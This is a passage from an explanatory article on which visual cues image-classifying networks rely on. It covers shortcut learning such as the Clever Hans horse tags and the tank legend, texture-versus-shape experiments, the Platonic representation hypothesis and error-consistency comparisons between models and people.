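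Each network draws a single picture. Given a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, the network returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel shows everything it can do. The first network draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, from 15 at a time, as parents of the next generation. They usually had no fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues then gave a second network the same layout with new random weights, and trained it by the standard method of small corrections until its skull looked identical.

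Each unit inside such a network also has a value at every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The copy, which Kumar and colleagues call an "imposter", is a patchwork in which the two sides become symmetrical only at the last layer. In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the copy, changing any single weight distorts the picture meaninglessly.

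The two networks use the same criterion, in the sense of what the answer depends on, because any change in the input changes both outputs alike. No test on inputs could therefore tell them apart. But they respond differently to changes in the network itself, such as those made by further training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes a related gap, in which two representations are equivalent on observed data but disagree under an intervention.

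Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are often organised like the copy, and that this harms creativity and later learning, but their evidence for large models is much thinner. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things in all three trials, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals every time. They concede that such signs fade as models grow, but argue that the disorder could remain inside, which makes the claim hard to check from answers alone. Their evidence from the skulls is stronger. To check whether the copy would look tidy under other combinations of units, they tried some, along with changes in random directions, and the copy still broke up where the bred skull did not. This makes the contrast between the skulls fairly convincing, but its extension to large models is still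 a conjecture.

### Simplicity, variety and convergence

A program is unlikely to learn a rule that switches from "car" to "bike" on some date in 2031, because training methods tend to favour simple rules. That tendency eliminates most of the million rules in the drawer example. Varied tests eliminate more, since each new kind of picture removes the rules that fail on it.

Simplicity alone doesn't lead to the human rule, however. For a program that receives four edge-direction totals, a weighted sum of them is about as simple as a rule can be, and the program cannot express "has room for passengers inside". As with "grue", what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Agreement across varied tests is better evidence for the human rule, at least if the tests include cases where the plausible rules give different answers.

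Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a much bolder case. They argue that as networks become more capable, their internal representations, the lists of numbers into which they turn each picture or sentence, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that have to do many things have less room to differ.
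- If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to reach it.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, and neither loses any information. Certain programs that learn which things occur together would then end up with a similarity between a and b that equals, up to a constant,

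log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If wheels appear in 10% of scenes, roads in 20%, and both in 8%, the fraction is 4, so they occur together four times as often as they would by chance. A program that learned from pictures and one that learned from text would arrive at the same number. The proof does not cover real captions, because they leave out most of what is in a picture. However, Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions brought language and vision models closer together.

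The paper's main measurement takes the pictures that one model places closest to a given picture and counts how many are also on a second model's list. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a varied set of tasks agreed with one another more than the weak ones did. Better language models, which were given captions instead of pictures, also agreed more with vision models. But that score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or between one and two shared neighbours in lists of ten. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 of a neighbour on a set of 1,024 picture-caption pairs, so the agreement is real, but most of each list still differs.

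#### What the later tests found

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways large models can look alike by accident. Some similarity scores rise when a model uses more numbers to represent each picture, even if the numbers are random. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled results.

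They then measured how strongly a language model's similarity to vision models correlated with its ability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the pictures at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart things are.

However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the drop can come from the way the correction treats the best match over layers, so they regard large-scale convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does find convergence in the large-scale pattern of relations, but this convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement in distances. None of these papers refutes the agreement on neighbours.

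Researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the claim that they approach reality, partly because the probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation, and so is the wrong kind of thing to converge to.

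The most important objection for the criterion question is in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which argues that similarity measures of this kind cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state inside a network occurs whenever the network receives a picture of a car, and also when it receives the patch of sea that a HOG detector mistook for one. The state could represent cars and occasionally occur by mistake, or it could represent "cars or certain waves" and involve no mistake. A second network with the same state would match the first under either reading, so the similarity between them cannot settle which reading is correct.

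Shared neighbours have a similar weakness. Cars, wheels and roads usually appear together, so a model that relied on wheels and one that relied on the road could place the same photographs side by side. Models could also converge with one another without converging with people, although Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks partly match activity in the brain. They limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, which excludes a program that only sorts cars from bikes. For a single purpose, they write, there may be effective shortcuts "detached from reality".

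### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement with a person's answers supports a shared criterion to the extent that a sorter with a different criterion would probably have disagreed. Suppose the sorter goes either by the same things as a person or by edge directions, and that the edge rule would match the person on 99.9% of ordinary photographs. A sorter using the edge rule would then have a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of agreeing on 1,000 photographs in a row. Seeing 1,000 agreements therefore raises the odds of the human criterion over the edge rule by a factor of only about 2.7.

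Suppose 20 photographs are taken with a tilted camera, and the edge rule has an even chance of matching the person on each, independently of the others. It would match on all 20 about once in a million times. Twenty agreements on these photographs are therefore much stronger evidence against the edge rule than the thousand ordinary ones, but they count only against that rule. A program that looked for wheels might pass both tests, and ruling it out would take pictures with the wheels hidden.

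Agreement is weaker evidence when the program learned from human answers to similar pictures. Training removes rules that don't match those answers, so any rule that remains will match them, however it does so. If the developer had included many tilted cars in the training set, and the program could learn to classify them, success on 20 more would no longer be surprising under most of the rival rules.

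Sometimes the criterion hardly matters. A car park operator with a fixed camera at the entrance may only need to know that the program will keep giving the same answers as an attendant. 1,000 random checks without a disagreement are good evidence that it will, as long as the camera, light and traffic stay much the same.

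## Which visual cues trained networks rely on

In a convolutional network, the kind of image network that replaced edge-direction sorters, training decides what the program measures. The basic step is still a small sliding filter, but the network has many of them, and their weights start out random. Each unit computes

value = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

In the first layer, the a's are the brightness values in a small patch of the picture. In later layers, they are the values of units in the previous layer. During training, the program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The first layer normally learns to detect edges, though nobody programs it to. Later layers combine edges into curves, and curves into circles and more complicated shapes.

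### A car detector inside a network

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined the units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, one at a time. Somewhat past the middle of the network they found a unit that detects cars. Its value is high when earlier units have detected windows in the upper part of its patch and wheels in the lower part. A much simplified version would be

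value = max(0, windows above + wheels below − 1)

The value is 0.7 when windows score 0.8 and wheels score 0.9. A shop front with windows and no wheels gives 0. A car lying on its roof also gives 0, because its wheels and windows are in the wrong places.

The criterion of windows above wheels has more to do with cars than the toy sorter's edge shares do. It involves two real parts of a car in their usual arrangement, which a person might well mention if asked how she recognises a car. Like the edge descriptions, it leaves out what the parts do. Buses also have windows above wheels, so the network needs other units to separate them from cars.

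The layer after the car detector spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they think it saves units. Suppose a car raises units A and B together, while one breed of dog raises only A and another raises only B. A later layer can then recognise a car when both units are raised. It would misclassify a picture with both breeds as a car, but the scheme works well as long as such pictures are rare. A layer with n units can carry only n completely separate signals, but far more if the signals are nearly separate.

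Superposition makes it hard to tell from single units what criterion a network uses. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated pictures to maximize its value, the pictures contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit seems to respond to each of these separately rather than to something they have in common.

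The car unit could have high values for photographs of cars because it responds to a texture often found on them, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers doubt that such units detect what they seem to detect. The weights are good evidence that the unit does detect cars, since they connect it to window and wheel units in the right positions. But the network's final answer also depends on many other units, and tracing one unit doesn't reveal how much the answer would change without it.

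### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to understand human language because he responded to subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him. He could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Researchers call this kind of criterion a shortcut. It gives right answers on the training distribution but fails on cases where the intended criterion would still work.

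The best-known shortcut in image classification also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two classifiers trained on the 9,963 photographs of the 2007 PASCAL collection. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that starts from hand-designed descriptions of small patches. Both did very well on the test set. To find out which parts of a picture mattered, the researchers divided each classifier's score among the pixels, so that

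R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = score

where R₁ is the share of the first pixel and d is the number of pixels. The method works backwards from the answer and gives each input of a unit a share that reflects its contribution.

For some horse photographs, most of the Fisher vector classifier's score came from the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The second result is stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, because the tag was the only thing that changed.

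The classifier also relied on other cues, since most of the horse photographs had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the score maps automatically and found that other horse answers depended on a horse with its rider, or on surroundings such as wooden hurdles. The test set came from the same collection and had the same tags, so the tag helped the classifier there too, and nobody noticed the problem for almost a decade.

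The neural network's score came mostly from the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag made almost no difference. But the network relied on a different shortcut for aeroplanes. It takes only square pictures, so a program pads the others at the borders, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the blue borders as evidence of an aeroplane, and a different kind of padding changed its output considerably. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the score maps by eye.

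In 2021, MIT's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* described a study, led by MIT doctoral student Brandon Carter, in which networks again relied on borders. His team covered up more and more of each picture for as long as the network stayed confident of its answer. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, were still confident with 95% of the picture covered. Networks trained on ImageNet could be more than 90% confident when shown less than a tenth of the picture, often from its borders, and people could not tell what the remaining parts showed. In some cases, a patch of sky or background was enough for a network to answer "traffic light" or "street sign".

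These remnants also occur with the right labels in the test pictures, so measuring accuracy doesn't expose the problem. The experiment proves that a remnant is enough for a confident answer, but not that the network ignores the rest of the picture when it is there. People can recognise a car from one headlight and still use the whole car when they see it. But the remnants often contained no recognisable piece of the object, which is troubling.

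### The tank legend

Textbooks and lecturers often illustrate shortcuts with a story about tanks. In a common version, researchers trained a network for the US Army on photographs of woods with and without camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted the photographs they had held back from training, but did no better than chance on the Army's own pictures. Someone then noticed that the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

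The writer Gwern collected dozens of versions for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that the story, as usually told, is not true. The versions contradict one another on nearly every detail. In some, the tanks appear on the sunny days, and in others the cue is the time of day or how a laboratory developed the film. The tanks may be American, Soviet or made of plywood. None of the versions leads back to a report of the experiment. The oldest printed version Gwern found is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book the same year without calling it a legend.

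In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and his colleague N. C. Randall worked on a real tank project at Philco-Ford, where they built a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related report from the same group describes a step that removes a picture's overall brightness, which would make the supposed shortcut hard to learn.

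The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk at about that time on a network that detected tanks. He suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Apparently nobody ever confirmed this. Gwern thinks people began to repeat Fredkin's suggestion as fact, which seems plausible, although the link between that talk and Kanal's project is a guess.

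Something very similar did happen to Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher. His project photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the important pixels showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advised photographing specimens in random order, even without knowing what might go wrong otherwise.

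Gwern accepts that shortcuts like this exist but argues that the tank story exaggerates how much damage they do. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when they tested it on PASCAL photographs, a large loss but far from total failure. Gwern also points out that developers now vary the brightness of training pictures and usually start from a network that has already learned from a large, varied collection. This earlier training makes shortcuts less likely but does not rule them out, since the network that used the blue borders had also been through it.

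### Texture against shape

A developer who knows about tags, borders and bubbles can remove them, because they are not part of the object. It is harder to tell which properties of the object itself a network uses. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a network that used only the outline would usually give the same answer as one that used only the fur.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture by making pictures in which the two conflict. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.) Each picture combined the shape from one photograph with the texture from another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The 1,280 pictures covered 16 everyday categories, including cars and bicycles, and were made only from photographs that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. Ten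 people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category, and the networks classified the same pictures.

Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. Many other answers matched neither, because some of the pictures were hard to recognise.

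The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It also performed better on most kinds of distorted images, although its training included none of those distortions. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a network trained on both sets and then further on the ordinary photographs reached 76.7%. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures, not the network's design.

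Another test suggests why ordinary training doesn't force a network to use overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and not their positions. The right label was among its top five guesses, out of 1,000 possible labels, for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0% of the repainted ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary networks may take a "shortcut" by relying on textures, because there is little need to learn anything harder when textures are enough.

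#### Local and global shape

In the same year, Baker, Lu and colleagues published *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, whose five experiments suggest that the contrast between texture and shape is too simple. In the first, they filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of some other object. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape in 5 cases and the texture in only 4. The network classified an aeroplane covered in otter fur as a "hatchet". So texture didn't determine the answers either, at least when the object was alone on a blank background.

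The next three experiments removed the normal texture in other ways. VGG-19 had the right label among its five best guesses for 2 of 20 glass figurines, 2 of 40 outline drawings and 20 of 40 black silhouettes. With the same silhouettes in red, the number dropped to 9. People recognise all of these easily. The network must have used some shape information to get half of the black silhouettes right, since nothing else in them could distinguish one object from another.

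The last experiment tested whether the network relied on local curves or overall form. Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that the network could recognise, including a hammer, a camel and a violin. In one version, they cut up each silhouette and rearranged the parts, which kept the local curves but destroyed the overall form. In the other, they kept the overall form but gave the edge small saw teeth. Two groups of ten people saw the altered silhouettes, mixed in with ordinary ones.

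| | Parts rearranged | Saw-toothed edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, right label among five best guesses | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, one second to look | 23% | 92% |
| People, unlimited time | 37% | 97% |

The test used only six silhouettes, and the network was allowed five guesses while people had one. But the network's results were the opposite of people's, which an easier scoring rule can't explain. VGG-19 apparently relied on local shape, such as the curve of a hammer's claw, and hardly at all on how the pieces fit together.

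### The 2025 correction

For several years, many researchers took it as settled that convolutional networks go by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment behind this view:

- The texture in the mixed pictures was not pure texture. It brought along colours and pieces of local shape, such as parts of outlines.
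- The texture covered the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from the whole picture therefore received more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The first objection is especially convincing for man-made things. Geirhos and colleagues often used a picture of many copies of an object as its texture, for example a crowd of bottles. Such a picture is full of small bottle shapes, so a network that answered "bottle" could have been relying on shape.

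A more general problem is that tests with conflicting cues also show only which cue a network prefers when the two disagree. The network could still depend mostly on the other cue in ordinary photographs.

#### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour, they turned the picture grey. Twenty people did the same task, without seeing any photograph twice. They had written category names instead of icons and a button for "not clear".

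The table shows what share of its original accuracy each network kept. The second ResNet50 has the same design as the first but a newer training recipe. ConvNeXtV2 is a more modern convolutional network, and CLIP was trained on pictures with captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
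| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet50 did better on images without texture than on shuffled pieces, which keep their texture. A network that relied mainly on texture should have done the reverse. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape, which agrees well with Baker's results on rearranged silhouettes. They then weakened two cues at a time in several photo collections. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

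#### How far the correction goes

The treatments differed in strength, which weakens the comparison between 80% and 28%. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing nearly all the texture might have reduced the network's performance much more. A stronger blur gave similar results, but it also removed more of the shape.

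Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. To check whether these lines caused the errors, Burgert and colleagues drew similar lines on unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle. So the lines caused some of the errors, but shuffling the pieces lowered accuracy much further.

The cues a network relies on also depend on the number of categories. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels instead of 16 broad ones, a ResNet50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture is probably more useful for telling two breeds of dog apart than for telling a dog from a car.

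Comparisons between people and a network are safer, because both received the same treatments. The standard ResNet50's performance fell more than people's under all four, and by far the most under the 6 by 6 shuffle. Even after the correction, this network's criterion differs from people's, but the difference is better described as "this network depends much more on intact local detail" than as "networks use texture and people use shape". People can also use local cues when the overall form is gone. They did far better on these shuffled photographs than on Baker's rearranged silhouettes, probably because the photographs still contained colour and texture.

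The earlier finding that ResNet-50 chose the texture category in most of the decided conflicts also stands, and the objections concern why it did so. Both studies also found that training can change how much a network of the same design relies on each cue. Training on Geirhos's repainted pictures raised the share of shape answers from 22% to 81%, and a newer training recipe raised ResNet50's accuracy on the 6 by 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%. Newer training does not guarantee high accuracy on the shuffle, however, since EfficientNet reached only 24%. Reliance on cues also varied with the task. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

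Some of the remaining gap between modern networks and people comes from the scoring. In the main results, an answer counts as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. If the network's most probable category is taken as its answer instead, ConvNeXtV2 keeps 75% without local shape, almost the same as people. The standard ResNet50 rises only to 36%.

CLIP came closest to people overall. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that training with language leads a network to use the cues people use. They may be right, but two networks trained without captions, DeiT and Swin, kept 73% and 71% without local shape, so language can't be the main reason for the improvement over older networks. CLIP also trained on far more pictures than most of the others. CLIP and people could still fail on different photographs.

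CLIP dates from 2021 and matches pictures with captions instead of answering questions about them, so its result is only weak evidence about which cues the vision-language models of 2026 use.

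## Testing whether machines and people judge images alike

CLIP keeps about as much of its accuracy as people do when a picture loses one cue, but they could still be making their errors on different pictures. Suppose a person and a program each label 90 of 100 photographs correctly. They might both get the same ten wrong, probably because something about those photographs makes them hard for both. But if they each get a different ten wrong, they disagree about 20 photographs, and whatever confuses the person doesn't confuse the program.

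Errors are also more informative than right answers because they come mostly from hard photographs, where different criteria are more likely to lead to different answers. If a hedge hides a car's wheels, a judge who relies on wheels will get it wrong, but one who relies on the roof line may still get it right.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It counts two judges as agreeing on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate judges will often agree by chance, so the measure, written κ (kappa), subtracts the agreement to be expected if their errors were independent:

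κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the judges' accuracies are p and q, the expected agreement is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q). A κ of 0 means the judges agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. A negative κ means their errors coincide less often than expected by chance.

If a person is right on 80 of 100 photographs and a model is right on 90, they would agree by chance on 74 of them (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). If they actually agree on 80, κ is 0.06 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.23. Five of the model's ten errors are then on photographs the person also got wrong, compared with the two expected by chance.

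The highest κ these two judges could reach is about 0.62. Even if the person also failed on all ten of the photographs that the model got wrong, the two would still differ on the person's other ten errors. They can therefore agree on at most 90 photographs, which caps κ at 0.16 ÷ 0.26. A model that is more accurate than people can't reach a κ of 1 with them, even if it makes only errors that people also make.

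Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more concrete meaning. They model one judge as copying some of the other's results, right or wrong, and answering the rest independently. If both judges are equally accurate, κ is the share copied. If their accuracies differ, κ must be corrected to give that share, which is about 19% in the example. No correction is needed when people are right on half of the pictures, so Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures of about that difficulty. Very easy pictures are useless for this purpose because κ is 0 if only one judge makes no errors, and the formula divides by zero if neither makes any.

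The measure is also noisy. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known benchmark. When Klein and colleagues computed intervals for published results, the general gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

In the first tests, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with people on line drawings, silhouettes and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were. Between networks and people, κ was close to zero for the drawings and the conflicting pictures, so knowing which of these images confused a network hardly helped predict which would confuse a person.

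### A record explained by blur

The model-vs-human benchmark combines 17 experiments of this kind. The pictures show objects from 16 categories, including cars and bicycles, and most are distorted, for example by noise or inverted colours. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern meant to cut off further visual processing, and then chose a category. The average κ between two people is 0.43.

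The previous record for a model was 0.31, set by Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify images. They suggested that learning to generate images might have made its errors more human. This would have mattered for theories of the brain too, since it is an open question whether human vision works partly by generating expectations of what it will see.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture from 224 pixels across to 64, which removes fine detail. The researchers gave shrunken or blurred pictures to a version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP that does not generate images, without retraining the model.

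| | Error consistency with people | Shape answers in cue conflicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Shrinking alone raised OpenCLIP's score above Imagen's, so generative training isn't needed to explain these results. Part of the gain probably comes from accuracy, because blurring lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which raised the maximum possible κ. Accuracy can't explain the whole gain, since Imagen was about as accurate as people and still scored only 0.31.

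Wolff and colleagues think the blur works because the human eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing also pass on little fine detail when a picture appears only briefly. A filter that copied the measured sensitivity of human vision at a fifth of a second gave a κ of 0.365, practically the same as the best blur.

The result is fair evidence about one part of the criterion. Blurring removes a picture's fine detail, and without that detail the model's errors became more like people's, so its use of fine detail was probably one of the differences between the model and people. But the network's weights stayed the same throughout. Someone who saw only the rise from 0.28 to 0.37 might have credited the model with a more human way of recognising objects, much as researchers had done with Imagen.

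Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest κ any model could achieve on this benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of only 67%. This maximum is higher than the average κ between two people because an ideal model could match the typical person more closely than people match one another. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its κ must approach zero.

### Eighty silhouettes

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes. The models included 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ten people had already classified the silhouettes for the 2018 study of texture and shape. They were right 71.9% of the time, and the average κ between pairs of them was 0.489.

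Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the human level of consistency: Claude Opus 4.6 (κ = 0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16, an ordinary image classifier, were both right on 76.2% of the silhouettes, but the classifier's κ was only 0.218. Newer models were not reliably closer to people. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but their κ values were lower, at 0.329 and 0.389.

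The test used only 80 silhouettes, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes the human average, so it matched people rather than surpassed them. Agreement between pairs of people also varied widely, with κ ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, the most typical person scored 0.616, so Opus 4.6 was about as close to the group as its most typical members were.

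This closeness did not extend to other tasks. In one, the models saw three objects and had to pick the one least similar to the other two. Opus 4.6 made the most common human choice 40.4% of the time, compared with 39% for always picking the same position. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 56.2%. Saying that a model "sees like a person" is therefore incomplete without specifying the task.

### The same wrong answer

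Error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answer a person or model gives. If a person mistakes a blurred bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for an oven, they count as agreeing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a stricter measure, the share of images both got wrong that they also put in the same wrong category.

They sorted the distortions in the model-vs-human pictures by how much each one lowered people's accuracy, then applied both measures. Technical settings are a poor guide to difficulty because a given strength of blur has no natural equivalent in noise or contrast. They left out the pictures on which people could only guess, because people's answers no longer agreed and so gave a model nothing consistent to match.

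Which models most resembled people depended on how distorted the pictures were. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did, but under heavy distortion they resembled people less. Vision transformers are a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Models trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP, did well at both levels of distortion. No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with one another. This does not contradict the silhouette results, because Xu and colleagues tested older models and used different pictures.

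People agreed strongly about which low-contrast pictures were too hard, but when two people got the same picture wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer. Two judges can therefore find the same picture difficult without being misled by the same thing in it.

A model can also learn people's mistakes directly. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) trained four small vision-language models in two ways, either on the correct labels or on the answers people had given in model-vs-human. It then compared the models with 145 observers from a separate experiment that used new pictures. When an observer had made an error, the models trained on human answers chose the same wrong category 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than those trained on correct labels.

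Across all answers, right and wrong, models trained on correct labels usually predicted people's choices better than models trained on human answers. They did better in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive. The models trained on human answers had mostly become worse at predicting whether an observer would be right. Hou also trained models on the answers people had given to a different picture of the same category. On unseen distortions from the original experiment, these models always predicted people's choices less well than models trained on the answers given to each picture itself, but in the new experiment this difference mostly vanished or reversed. The models had learned something about human mistakes, but only a little of it carried over to the new experiment.

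### Shared errors without a shared criterion

Two judges can have a κ well above zero just because some pictures are hard for almost anyone. Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs are very dark. Two judges who look for different things each fail on half of the dark ones and on 5% of the rest, and within each group their errors are independent. Each is right 86% of the time, so their expected agreement is 75.9%. On average they will agree on 82.4% of the photographs, which gives a κ of about 0.27, nearly what OpenCLIP scored before the blur. The benchmark reduces this problem by calculating κ separately for each strength of distortion, but pictures with the same distortion can still differ in difficulty.

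Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort any list into the same order by different steps. The output of both depends on the list in the same way, so they share a criterion and differ only in procedure, like the two networks that drew the same skull. With image classifiers, even a shared criterion remains uncertain, because the judges have been compared only on the test pictures.

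The word "necessary" also needs qualifying, because two people who used the same criterion and erred only through lapses of attention would have a κ near zero. This is one reason the experiments show pictures so briefly. Wolff and colleagues point out that people with more time make few errors, and that most of those are random slips.

### Odd one out

In one kind of similarity test, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, which shows the two she finds most alike. The test doesn't need right and wrong answers. A collection called THINGS contains 4.7 million such choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. Two people who see the same three pictures agree only about two-thirds of the time.

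From a network's internal representations of the three pictures, a program can calculate a similarity S for each pair. The odd one out is the picture that does not belong to the most similar pair. To allow for the variation in people's answers, Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, turn the similarities into probabilities. They give each picture a weight that grows with the similarity of the other two. For picture a, with b and c as the others, it is

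weight of a = exp(S(b, c) ÷ T)

where T sets how random the choices are. The probability that the model picks a is this weight divided by the sum of all three weights. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a car and a bicycle, 1 for the car and a dog, and 0.5 for the bicycle and the dog. With T = 1, the model picks the dog 63% of the time, the bicycle 23% and the car 14%.

People shown a fox, a cat and a starfish mostly pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture, according to Lampinen and Greff (2025) in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. A model that can name hundreds of makes of car may also fail to capture that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal. This is unsurprising for a network trained only on labels, since it is never tested during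 training on whether it places cars closer to aeroplanes than to lizards.

#### Training on human similarity judgements

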